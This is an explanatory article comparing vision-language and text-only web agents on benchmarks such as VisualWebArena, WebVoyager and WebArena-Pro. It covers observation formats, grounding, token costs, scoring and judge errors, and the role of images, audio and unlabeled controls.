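# Why vision-language models do better than text-only models as web agents, and where they still fail

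## What does a web agent see, and how does it act?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a browser. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find the cheapest charging cable and put it in my cart", and the model reads a page, clicks or types something, and reads the result, roughly as a human visitor would. Scripts have filled in web forms for decades, but each script works only on the pages it was written for, while a web agent has to handle sites that nobody prepared for it.

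A text-only language model receives no images, so it works from the page's code or an outline of that code. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input, so it can also work from a screenshot. VLMs often do better, as one would expect given that people design websites to be looked at and much of an online shop is photographs. But the size of the advantage varies a great deal between kinds of task, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent received at each step and how the researchers decided whether it had succeeded.

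Researchers measure web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. MiniWoB (2017) consists of simple form-filling and button-clicking exercises. Mind2Web (2023) contains recordings of people doing more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office, which anyone can run privately and reset to the same starting point. WorkArena covers office chores, such as ordering equipment, on the business platform ServiceNow.

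### The loop

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a web agent as a loop of observing and acting. At each step, the model receives an observation, which is the information about the current page that the researchers have chosen to give it, and replies with one action. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, performs that action in a browser and sends back the next observation. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or runs out of steps.

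Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built a copy of Amazon in which one task is to find the cheapest item under Electronics and add it to the cart. They print the observation an agent gets once the category is in order of price, and the steps around it are easy to fill in:

1. The agent gets the instruction and the shop's front page. It clicks the link to Electronics.
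2. The Electronics page comes back in its default order. The agent sets the "Sort by" menu to lowest price first.
3. The sorted list comes back, with a USB-C charging cable at $7.99 on top and a $24.99 speaker below it. The agent clicks "Add to cart" next to the cable.

The agent then gets one more observation, which a careful agent uses to check that the cart count has gone from 0 to 1. The agent sends a closing message and the run ends.

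A web agent never sees the whole website. In Enomoto and colleagues' notation, the site is in a state *s*, which includes records on the server, and the observation *o* is a function of that state. The model picks its next action from the instruction, the current *o*, and some record of earlier observations and actions. Because the agent sees only part of *s*, a page can show a "Saved" message when nothing has changed on the server, and an agent that trusts the message will stop too early.

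Experiments differ in when they cut a run off. Enomoto and colleagues allow 15 steps and count anything longer as a failure. Yin and colleagues allow 40 actions and score the site's final state, so an agent that did the job but never declared it finished still passes. A failed click does not usually end a run. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a widely used harness that includes the error message in the next observation. If an auto-complete menu covers the search button, for instance, the agent learns that the click failed and can try something else.

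### One button in several forms

The cable's "Add to cart" button can reach the agent in quite different shapes. The first is HTML, the code of the page. An invented fragment for the cable might look like this:

```html
<li class="card grid-item" data-sku="48213">
  <a href="/p/48213"><img src="/img/48213.jpg" alt=""></a>
  <a href="/p/48213">USB-C charging cable</a>
  <span class="price">$7.99</span>
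  <button class="btn btn-primary" style="z-index:2">Add to cart</button>
</li>
```

The browser turns this code into a tree of nested elements called the DOM (document object model), and papers often use "HTML" and "DOM" interchangeably. The HTML contains a lot that no shopper needs, such as class names and stock numbers, but it does not contain the photograph. The image line holds a file name and a slot for a short description, which this imaginary shop left empty, as many real ones do.

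Browsers also produce an accessibility tree, a shortened text outline of the page's elements for the screen readers that blind people use. It keeps each element's role, its text and a few properties:

```
[21] listitem
  [22] link 'USB-C charging cable'
  [23] StaticText '$7.99'
  [25] button 'Add to cart'
```

The harness adds the numbers so that the agent can refer to elements. The amount of detail in the tree can vary. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on training web agents, tries a "rich" tree that records, for example, whether a button opens a menu, and a "simple" tree that gives little more than a number and a label for each element. The rich tree is harder to train on because it is longer.

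A plain screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels, for example 1,280 by 720, with no lines the model can quote. A person would see a white card with a coiled cable, a price, and an orange rectangle whose centre is 320 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The model has to work out from appearance alone that the orange rectangle is a button.

A set-of-marks screenshot has a box and a number drawn over every element that the agent can click. The technique comes from work on photographs. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed that GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, could describe a picture well but could hardly give accurate coordinates for a dog in it. So they used segmentation software to divide each picture into regions and printed a number or letter on every region. They wanted "speakable" marks because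 a model can write "12" far more easily than it can write the outline of a lamp. A number in the middle of a large object can land on a small one in front of it, so their procedure places the marks for the smallest regions first.

On a web page the segmentation step falls away, because the browser already knows the rectangle of every element. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, a benchmark whose tasks all depend on images, draw the boxes with a JavaScript program. Along with the marked picture, their agent gets a text list of the same elements, in which the cable's button would appear as:

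```
[24] [IMG] [Image, description: a coiled white cable]
[25] [BUTTON] [Add to cart]
```

The upper line holds a caption, a sentence that a separate model wrote about the image. Captions give a text-only model some of an image's content, and Koh and colleagues also pass them to their VLM agents.

Combinations of this kind are common. The agent in *Plan-MCTS* (2026), which searches over alternative plans, gets a set-of-marks screenshot so that it can pick targets by number, and an accessibility tree because the tree leaves out decorative clutter. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues supply screenshots because code and tree leave out how the page looks, including overlapping elements and the contents of images.

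Agents with and without images often differ in other ways too. The screenshot-only agents of Yin and colleagues get only the instruction and the screenshot. Their text-based agents also get the current web address, the last action and any error message. A performance gap between the two therefore cannot be explained by images alone.

### Naming a number or naming a point

Once the agent has chosen the cable's button, it can identify it by element number, as in `click('25')`, or by a point on the screenshot, as in `mouse_click(320, 540)`, which is called coordinate clicking. WebArena and BrowserGym accept both.

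Numbering the elements on a page makes it easier for a model to choose one. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the choice becomes a classification problem, with each numbered element as an option. The harness can also reject a number that does not occur on the page. But the model cannot act on an element that the harness left off the list. Koh and colleagues chose numbers in 2024 because they wanted to test reasoning rather than pointing, and many models at the time had not been explicitly trained to point precisely at small details.

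A model that clicks by coordinates has to produce the location itself, so the click can land anywhere, including on blank space. Coordinate formats differ by developer, so Yin and colleagues ask Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for pixels, and Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models for positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, which the harness converts to pixels. In a 1,280 by 720 window, the button at pixel (320, 540) is at (250, 750) on that grid. They also vary the window size, from 1,024 by 768 for Claude to 1,600 by 900 for GPT models, because a VLM can click less accurately at sizes far from those it was trained on.

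Either way, the agent must turn an intended step ("click the search button") into an action on the right element or point of the page, which is called grounding. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) treat grounding as a separate stage. Their agent, SeeAct, first describes in words what it intends to do. The harness must then extract from that description an element, an operation such as Click or Type, and sometimes a value, such as a date to enter. Simple text processing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well, but identifying the element is the hard part. To test the plan separately, the researchers also use oracle grounding, in which a person reads the model's description and carries out the step.

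Enomoto and colleagues use the term "grounding error" more narrowly, counting only actions that the browser rejects, for example because the element does not exist or something covers it. They would not count a valid click on the wrong product's button, which is the central case for Zheng and colleagues.

### How large each form is

Models read text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can process at once, and longer inputs cost more and take longer. A VLM also converts a picture into tokens, and their number depends on the picture's size and the model.

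Zheng and colleagues describe a page of 423 elements that came to 186,490 tokens as HTML and 1,445 as a screenshot, a ratio of about 129 to 1. That page is an extreme case, and the average ratio across the training portion of their cleaned Mind2Web data is about 30 to 1. They counted the page's text with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and newer tokenizers would probably give a smaller figure. Enomoto and colleagues measured the length of the whole input at each step on WorkArena, using GPT-5.1. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports the average length of the accessibility tree on WebArena for several models.

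| Measured on | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page (SeeAct, 2024) | 186,490 | – | 1,445 |
| Mind2Web, average page in training data | 128,827 | – | 4,240 |
| WorkArena, average step (2026) | 56,653 | 6,720 | 7,446 together with the tree |
| WebArena, average step (2026) | – | 6,116 (GPT-5.1) to 7,158 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | – |

On WorkArena, including a screenshot with the accessibility tree lengthens the input by around 730 tokens, while replacing the tree with HTML lengthens it by about 50,000. Screenshots seemed to save so many tokens in 2024 because they were being compared with raw HTML. They save far fewer when compared with an accessibility tree.

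Including earlier pages in the input quickly makes it longer. In the WorkArena experiments, adding the trees from the past four steps raised the input from 6,720 to 26,184 tokens, and adding nine steps raised it to 39,011. Including only what had changed between steps reduced the nine-step figure to 13,670. Much of the repeated material is redundant. In Mind2Web recordings, Kwon and Lee found that 52.9% of the steps people took within a page did not change its elements. Some harnesses truncate the page text. Koh and colleagues cut it off at 3,840 tokens for most of their models, so the agent never receives the rest as text.

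### Who decides that the task is done

Most papers report the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. For tasks that ask a question, they usually compare the agent's answer with a reference. WebArena requires an exact match for things like a customer's name, and uses a looser rule elsewhere that looks for certain words anywhere in the reply. Where wording can vary, it has a language model judge whether the two answers mean the same, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" both count. Fixed rules can also handle some of this variation. The checker in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark built on past versions of websites, treats "thirteen" as a number and does not find "10" inside "100". A few WebArena tasks have no solution, such as finding the phone number of a shop that lists none, and the agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

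If the task is to change something, the checker has to inspect the site. One WebArena task tells the agent to ask on a forum whether one needs a car in New York. WebArena's program opens the newest post and checks for the right forum in its address and the right words in its text. Yin and colleagues compare the site's records before and after the run. Each task lists changes that must happen and data that must stay the same. An agent told to mark five unread invoice emails as read gets partial credit for marking four, but it passes only if it marks all five and no unrelated messages.

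Tasks about pictures need different checks. Many products could satisfy a request for a green hoodie under $10, so Koh and colleagues have a second VLM look at what the agent bought and answer questions such as whether it is green. This second model can also misread a picture. Models judge some ordinary text tasks too. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a commercial agent, scores some WebArena answers by a majority vote among five copies of GPT-4.1.

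Live websites are harder to test agents on because researchers cannot inspect the sites' records. Researchers can replay recorded pages and compare each action with what a person did, but this penalises an agent for taking a different and equally good route. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead marks "key nodes", steps that every route to the goal must pass through, and checks for those on the live site. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. On 40 tasks, a model trained on the recordings got 44.3% of replayed steps right against 15.5% for GPT-3.5, but on the live sites it reached 25.5% of the key nodes and GPT-3.5 reached 35.4%. Live sites also change. Of the 780 Mind2Web tasks selected for *WebCanvas*, 96 no longer worked about a year after that dataset's release.

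Automatic checks make mistakes even on sites that don't change. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed runs of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena, under four settings. In each setting, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 tasks that the agent had in fact completed, which would raise its success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to the site that the checker missed. Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, their corrections could only raise scores, and the audit does not measure how often the checker passes a run that it should have failed.

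The errors also affect agents unequally. Two of the settings tied at 49 successes under the automatic check but had 58 and 61 after review. An audited release called WebArena-Verified has checked reference answers and fixed scoring rules, which is why *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it. Scores on that release are not directly comparable with scores on the original WebArena.

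## How much do images raise success on web tasks?

Researchers can measure what images contribute by running an agent on the same tasks twice and changing only what it receives about each page. Koh and colleagues did this in 2024 on VisualWebArena, whose tasks all depend on images. OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks from page text, while its vision version, GPT-4V, completed 16.37% from set-of-marks screenshots. On more ordinary websites, the gain varies greatly between sites, and the best scores have risen substantially since 2024.

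### Tasks that need pictures

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three sites that researchers host themselves. Two come from WebArena: Shopping, an online shop with product pages from Amazon, and Reddit, a forum whose 31,464 posts include memes, charts and photographs. Koh and colleagues added Classifieds, a second-hand marketplace with 65,955 listings from Craigslist. Six graduate students wrote task templates with blanks for things like the item, its colour and its price range, and filled in each template about three ways.

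In a typical task, the agent has to find a green polo shirt on a site where only the photograph shows the colour. In 229 tasks (25.2%), the instruction includes one or more pictures, a format researchers call interleaved image-text input. In one of these, the agent is given a picture of a man in a shirt and has to add something similar to a wish list. Forty-six tasks in the whole benchmark have no solution, as do a few in WebArena.

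Seven college students completed 88.7% of a sample of 230 tasks. One added an item to the cart instead of the wish list. Others gave up after searching five or ten minutes for a post with a specific image, or didn't check every page of results for the cheapest product. Koh and colleagues point out that a strong agent would not lose patience this way, so 88.7% is not an upper limit for agents.

### What each kind of input added

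Koh and colleagues gave every agent three worked examples and had it pick elements by number. They tested four kinds of observation:

- the accessibility tree alone
- the tree plus captions from a small model called BLIP-2, covering every image on the page and in the instruction
- the tree, the captions and a plain screenshot
- a set-of-marks screenshot with its text list of elements, plus the captions

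| Observation | Model | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 5.56% | 4.76% | 9.23% | 7.25% |
| Tree and captions | GPT-4 | 8.55% | 8.57% | 16.74% | 12.75% |
| Tree, captions and screenshot | GPT-4V | 8.12% | 12.38% | 19.74% | 15.05% |
| Set-of-marks and captions | GPT-4V | 9.83% | 17.14% | 19.31% | 16.37% |
| People | – | 91.07% | 87.10% | 88.39% | 88.70% |

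Success rose by 9.12 percentage points from the accessibility tree alone to the marked screenshot. Captions account for 5.50 of those points (60%), the screenshot for 2.30 (25%) and the marks for 1.32 (15%). The agents solved 66 tasks with the tree alone, 116 with captions added, 137 with the screenshot and 149 with the marks.

So most of the gain came from captions, which gave the model making the decisions a text description of the images. Captions probably help so much partly because they supply information missing from the instruction. In the 229 tasks with a picture in the instruction, an agent without captions that is told to "find this" can't tell what "this" is. Captions also help with simple searches. When the task was to open a post with a picture of a keyboard, GPT-4 with only the accessibility tree guessed from the titles. It opened the most popular post in a forum about mechanical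 keyboards, but that post's picture didn't show a keyboard. The other GPT-4 agents found a correct post.

The 60% share also depends on the order in which Koh and colleagues added the inputs. They added captions first and did not test screenshots without captions. A VLM that can read the product photo in a screenshot already has much of the information in the caption, so if they had added screenshots first, they would probably have attributed a good part of the captions' gain to screenshots.

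The 2.30-point gain from the screenshot itself is the least certain, because the model changed along with the input. The agents without images ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and those with images ran on a separate vision preview of it, so some of the gain could come from the model. The gains from captions and marks do not have this problem, since each was measured between two runs of the same model.

The 1.32-point gain from the marks is also uncertain, because a success rate of about 16% on 910 tasks has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so chance could explain much of it. The results by site are more informative. With marks, GPT-4V solved ten more tasks on Reddit and four more on Classifieds, but two fewer on Shopping. (These figures follow the paper's table; its prose swaps the Reddit and Classifieds numbers.) Koh and colleagues attribute the gains on Reddit and Classifieds to the many small,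 closely packed images there, where the accessibility tree does not help the agent tell neighbouring elements apart.

### A weak model gains little from seeing

Google's Gemini-Pro completed 2.20% of tasks with the accessibility tree, 3.85% with captions, 6.04% with a screenshot, and 5.71% with a marked screenshot. Its relative gain was larger than GPT-4's, but its best score was still below GPT-4's score with no images. Two open VLMs did far worse. IDEFICS-80B completed under 1% of tasks with either kind of screenshot, and CogVLM completed 0.33%. Both models accept only short inputs, so Koh and colleagues had to cut the page text to 640 tokens. That put them at a further disadvantage, but the screenshots did not help them.

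Captions did not help weak text-only models much. With captions, Llama-2-70B's success rate fell from 1.10% to 0.66%, and Mixtral's rose from 1.76% to 1.87%. These models could hardly complete any multi-step task, so extra information about the images made little difference. A stronger text-only model, Llama-3-70B, reached 9.78% with captions and beat a VLM, Gemini-Flash-1.5, which reached 6.59% with marked screenshots.

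Other changes to an agent can matter as much as adding images. When Koh and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in Gemini-Pro's prompt, its success rate rose from 2.86% with none to 6.04% with three. That gain is close to the one Gemini-Pro got from captions and a screenshot together.

### Which tasks gained most

Koh and colleagues also rated the visual difficulty of each task. Easy tasks require recognising only colours, shapes or the presence of an object such as a cat. Medium tasks involve patterns, meaning or large text. Hard tasks involve several images, small or long text, or fine details.

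| Visual difficulty | Accessibility tree | Tree and captions | Set-of-marks and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.0% | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Medium | 7.3% | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| Hard | 4.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |

Koh and colleagues conclude that image input helps especially on hard visual tasks, which is true relative to captions. The marked screenshot raised success over captions by about half on hard tasks and about a quarter on easy ones. A one-line caption often gives the colour of a blanket but seldom includes the small print on a packet. Compared with the bare tree, though, the largest gain in points was on easy tasks, at 12.4 points against 7.6 on hard ones.

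The results on tasks that require reading text inside an image, which make up 17.1% of the benchmark, fit this account. Adding a screenshot to the captions raised GPT-4's success on these tasks from 6.4% to 12.2%, but raised its success over all tasks by less than a fifth. The agent with marks still did worse on these tasks than on the rest, completing 13.4% of them compared with 16.9% of the others.

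The agent with marks succeeded on 18.9% of the tasks that require finding one exact image, slightly more than its 16.2% on other tasks. Only about 79 tasks require this, so the difference is roughly two tasks. The other GPT-4 agents and Gemini-Pro did worse on exact matching than on the rest of the benchmark.

GPT-4V with marks completed 19.0% of the tasks that had a picture in the instruction and 14.9% of the others. Koh and colleagues think the tasks with pictures are more manageable once the agent has understood the picture. GPT-4 with the bare tree did worse on them, as expected, since it never received the pictures. Gemini-Pro also generally did worse on them, even when it could see the pictures. Koh and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble with prompts that mix images and text. So, at least in early 2024, a model that accepted images could not necessarily use a picture as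 part of a request.

### On ordinary websites

The VisualWebArena gains are on tasks that people wrote specifically to require images. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a broader mix in *WebVoyager*, with 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub, Google Flights and BBC News. They took some tasks from Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style, and checked them by hand. They left out sites that require a login.

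The WebVoyager agent ran on the vision version of GPT-4 Turbo. It received set-of-marks screenshots and the text of the interactive elements, and it could take at most 15 steps. A comparison agent ran on GPT-4 and received only the accessibility tree. Human judges found that the agent with screenshots completed 59.1% of the tasks and the text-only agent 40.1%.

The 19-point average hides enormous differences between sites:

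| Site | Accessibility tree | Screenshots | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flights | 7.1% | 59.5% | +52.4 |
| Coursera | 23.8% | 73.8% | +50.0 |
| Booking | 2.3% | 43.2% | +40.9 |
| Amazon | 31.7% | 58.5% | +26.8 |
| Wolfram Alpha | 58.7% | 63.0% | +4.3 |
| GitHub | 61.0% | 63.4% | +2.4 |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 62.8% | 65.1% | +2.3 |
| ESPN | 36.4% | 38.6% | +2.2 |
| Allrecipes | 55.6% | 53.3% | −2.3 |

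Google Flights, Coursera and Booking account for half of the total gain. GitHub, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Allrecipes show essentially no effect, since each site has only 40-odd tasks and a difference of two or three points is a single task. He et al. note that these four sites contain a lot of text, which the model had difficulty reading from a screenshot. On Booking and Google Flights, the agent has to operate calendars, whose accessibility trees are long and hard to follow.

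He and colleagues replaced the page's full text with screenshots and the text of buttons and links, so their WebVoyager agent had to read the body of the page from the image. Koh and colleagues mostly kept the page's text and added to it. The 19 points are therefore what the WebVoyager agent gained from seeing the layout minus what it lost by giving up the full text. He and colleagues suggest adding text from the HTML on sites like these.

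Even on one site, the size of the gain depended on the model. On Google Flights, the agent's success rate, as scored by an automatic judge, was 51.6% with GPT-4 Turbo, 28.6% with GPT-4o and 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o often failed to select "one way" for a one-way trip, and Claude had trouble filling in the basic flight details.

### How the judge changes the gap

He and colleagues also had GPT-4V score the runs from the screenshots. By its scoring, the agent with screenshots had a success rate of 57.1% and the text-only agent 44.3%, which reduces the gap from 19.0 points to 12.8. On Amazon, the gap falls from 26.8 points to 9.8.

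Any judge that makes mistakes will tend to understate the gap between two agents. Suppose the judge passes a share *a* of the runs that really succeeded and a share *b* of those that really failed. An agent whose true success rate is *r* then gets a score of *ar* + *b*(1 − *r*), so the measured gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by *a* − *b*. If the judge made the same kinds of mistake on both of He and colleagues' agents, their figures imply that *a* is about 0.85 and *b* about 0.17. Such a judge would agree with people on about 84% of runs, close to the 85.3% they measured on a sample of 300 tasks. So the automatic score probably understates the benefit of screenshots by about a third.

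Other judges can be worse. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), 14 model configurations judged runs on VisualWebArena and a set of desktop tasks. Without special prompting, they caught between 34% and 78% of the failed runs.

People also mix up the two sets of scores. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) gives WebVoyager's results as 44.3% for text and 59.1% for vision, but the first score is from GPT-4V's judgments and the second is from human judges.

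Text-only agents have also improved a great deal since He and colleagues' comparison. The same 2026 paper lists the text-only agent Agent-E at 73.1% on the WebVoyager tasks, well above the original agent with screenshots. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, a score-tracking web page, had a set-of-marks agent on GPT-5 in first place with 90.6% and an accessibility-tree agent on Gemini 3 Flash with 85.6%. The two agents run on different models, so the five-point gap doesn't measure what images add. The page also has a second entry for the same tree agent and model at 74.4%, 11 points below the first, so a five-point lead means very little.

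### VisualWebArena scores in 2026

VisualWebArena scores have more than tripled since the original paper. In 2024, the set-of-marks agent completed 19.78% of the tasks with GPT-4o. The systems below came later, and the best of them completes 58.3%.

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) reached 48.7% on VisualWebArena with small open models, about three times the score of GPT-4V with marked screenshots. Like the caption agents of 2024, its 32-billion-parameter decision model reads descriptions written by a VLM, here one with 4 billion parameters, and receives no images. Hwang and colleagues attribute most of the result to the way their harness divides up pages and actions. They did not rerun VisualWebArena without the harness, but on a 165-task subset of WebArena the same decision model scored 19.4% in a minimal harness and 58.8% in theirs.

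WALT, an agent that runs on GPT-5, reached a 52.9% success rate. Before the test, it explores each website and builds tools for common operations. Andrade and colleagues took an agent that completed 45% of tasks and added a second model call that checks its work and returns it for correction if something is wrong. This raised the completion rate to 54% and used 2.2 times as many tokens.

In *PANDO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report the highest score, with an agent that learns as it works through the 910 tasks. It saves routines that worked, such as setting a price filter, and rules that stop it from repeating failed actions. The team had found that agents got stuck repeating an action in 34–42% of the failures they examined among tasks with pictures in the instruction. In an experiment on 300 tasks, these rules and routines produced most of the improvement in success.

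| System | Success on VisualWebArena |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V with set-of-marks, 2024 (Koh and colleagues) | 16.4% |
| Small open models (Hwang and colleagues) | 48.7% |
| WALT on GPT-5 | 52.9% |
| Agent with a checking step (Andrade and colleagues) | 54.0% |
| PANDO (Li and colleagues) | 58.3% |
| People | 88.7% |

Newer agents do not always score higher. *SCAFFOLD* (September 2026), whose agent also builds up skills, reports success rates of 32.1% on Classifieds, 35.8% on Reddit and 41.0% on Shopping.

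These systems outperform the 2024 agents because they use better models, check their work, remember what they have learned and handle pages in smaller pieces, not because they get more pictures. That makes it risky to apply the 2024 shares to current agents. An agent with GPT-4's planning skills may get lost before the checkout even if it sees the product photo. A better planner more often gets far enough for the photo to matter, so images could now add more points. But it may also work out more from titles and descriptions, in which case images would add fewer. Settling this would require repeating the four-way comparison with a current model and harness.

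The scores in the table are also not strictly comparable. Andrade and colleagues corrected errors in the benchmark's scoring scripts before they ran their agent. When Li and colleagues ran WALT themselves, they got 45.2%, 7.7 points below its published score. Their own agent carries what it learns from each task to the next, while Hwang and colleagues reset their agent's memory after every task. Agents can also benefit from what earlier runs have left on a site. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), which compares ways of presenting a page to an agent, reports six successes of this kind in an audit of VisualWebArena runs. Removing them reversed one of the paper's comparisons.

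In the same paper, the vision agents had to click by coordinates, which succeeded far less often than naming elements. Such an experiment can make vision look worse than it is, because the agents that see the page also have the harder way of clicking. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by having all their agents name elements.

### Taking away sound and video

A newer experiment measures what an agent loses when it cannot access the sound and video on a page. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, including imitations of Gmail, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. They discarded any candidate task that a test agent solved on its first attempt. Of the 300 tasks, 79 depend on audio or video, such as a question about whether anyone solders in an electronics video. The other 221 need only text and still images.

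OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place, each completing 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. Both are coding assistants that Kerboua and colleagues connected to a browser. Kimi 3.1 Pro, in a similar harness called OpenCode, followed with 60.7%.

These agents could choose when to take a screenshot, and they rarely took one. Over the 300 tasks, Claude Code took 76 screenshots and Codex took 89, fewer than one for every three tasks. In the same runs, Claude Code searched the text of pages 1,307 times. Agents in a simpler harness, which got a marked screenshot along with the accessibility tree, did much worse, with a best score of 30.3%. This is not evidence that screenshots hurt, because the harnesses differ in many other ways. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 29.3% in the simpler harness and 48.0% in OpenCode.

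Kerboua and colleagues measured how much access to media helps by rerunning the 79 audio and video tasks without the tools that normally transcribe speech and return still frames from videos. After the runs, they also picked out 43 tasks that an agent could not solve from titles, thumbnails or other page data.

| Model | Media access | All 79 tasks | 43 tasks that need the media |
|---|---|---|---|
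| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 26.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Transcripts and frames | 57.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Transcripts and frames | 38.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct audio and video | 41.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | None | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Transcripts and frames | 19.0% | 16.3% |

Without the tools, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on the 43 tasks fell from 48.8% (21 solved) to 14.0% (six solved). It may have guessed some of those six, since some of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Kerboua and colleagues attribute Gemini's single success to a lucky guess. Claude's drop is proportionally larger than the 2024 gap between GPT-4V with marked screenshots (16.37%) and GPT-4 with the accessibility tree alone (7.25%). The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the 43 tasks come from a stricter filter that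 excludes anything solvable from the surrounding page.

Gemini 3.1 Pro can also take audio and video directly, which allows a comparison like the one between captions and screenshots. It solved 13 of the 79 tasks without media access, 30 with transcripts and still frames, and 33 with the recordings. Transcripts and frames therefore raised the total by 17 tasks, compared with 20 for the recordings. That is an even larger share of the gain than captions provided in VisualWebArena, although a model still needs vision to use the frames.

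Almost all of the improvement was on video. Of the 43 tasks, 23 depend on video and 20 on audio. With transcripts and frames, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the video tasks and three of the audio tasks. Gemini solved two audio tasks when given the recordings directly.

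## What does a screenshot tell an agent that the page's code does not?

A screenshot shows an agent what is in a page's photographs, where each element appears, and which elements cover others. The code lacks this information because photographs are stored in separate files and the browser works out the layout only when it draws the page. A screenshot also takes up far less of a model's input than the code does. These differences help explain why vision-language models do better on VisualWebArena and WebVoyager, although a model can sometimes get the same information without any images.

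### Photographs, and the writing in them

In the keyboard task on VisualWebArena, the text-only GPT-4 agent received each post's title, author and number of comments. It failed because its input did not include what the pictures showed. In a sample forum page from Koh and colleagues' prompt, the photo of a homemade pumpkin loaf appears only as `[9] [IMG] [ ]`, an element number, an image tag and an empty slot. The agent guessed from the titles and could not check its guess, because the text did not indicate which posts had a keyboard in their picture.

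The agent that read captions passed, so the task shows that an agent needs information about the picture, but it doesn't show that the model choosing the actions has to see the picture.

Writing inside a picture is harder to replace with a caption. In another task, the instruction included a photo of a skyline and asked the agent to open that city's forum. GPT-4V with set-of-marks noticed the UPMC and PNC logos on two buildings, concluded that the city was Pittsburgh, and opened the right forum. The agent that relied on a captioning model had only the description "city skyline with many tall buildings" and could not identify the city. The loss of such text in captions probably also explains why screenshots helped so much on the benchmark's text-reading tasks, since the text in a chart or a meme is usually what matters.

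Web developers can close part of this gap by attaching a written description to an image, which the browser copies into the accessibility tree. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports how often app developers do this. It covers Android apps, not web pages, but the apps' trees serve screen readers in the same way. In AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of people carrying out tasks on phones, 57.3% of the elements that needed a description had one. For images alone, the figure was 58.4%.

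The true gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because software cannot tell decorative images from meaningful ones, and some of the images without descriptions did not need them. In Rico, a 2017 collection, only 17.7% of elements had descriptions, but the two collections cover different apps, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not treat the difference as progress over time.

### Controls without names

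The things an agent has to click can also lack descriptions. A shop's search button may be a magnifying glass with no text. A person recognises the icon at once, but if the developer gave it no description, the tree contains only a nameless button. In AndroidControl, 37% of tappable graphics without text had no description. Text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers lacked one most often, at 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. Some of these have a visible label beside them, which anyone looking at the screen can read but a screen reader can only sometimes find.

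Benchmarks may make this problem look smaller than it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified the elements people tapped in the recordings and found that, among graphics without text, the tapped ones had descriptions nine percentage points more often than the untapped ones across the same screens. About 5.5 of those points arose because people tapped more often on better-labelled screens, and the other 3.5 because they tapped the better-labelled icons on a given screen. An agent trained or tested on such recordings therefore encounters targets that are easier to identify than the typical icon. Whether this inflates success rates depends on what people later ask the agent to do, which cannot be determined from the recordings.

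A harness can find some of these controls without help from the site. WebChallenger, Hwang and colleagues' harness, counts an element as clickable if it has a button-like tag or role, a click handler, or a style that turns the mouse pointer into a hand. These rules catch buttons that a developer made from generic boxes, but they don't supply names, so the model's input may show that an element is clickable without showing what it does.

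Some interfaces leave even less in the code. Many maps, games and drawing tools paint pixels directly onto a rectangular area called a canvas, which is a single element in the DOM whatever the program has painted there. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, note a similar problem with pages embedded from another website, such as a payment form inside a shop's checkout. Browsers restrict access to the code of such pages for security reasons, but a screenshot shows whatever is visible in them. Office software drawn on a canvas causes problems even for agents that can see it.

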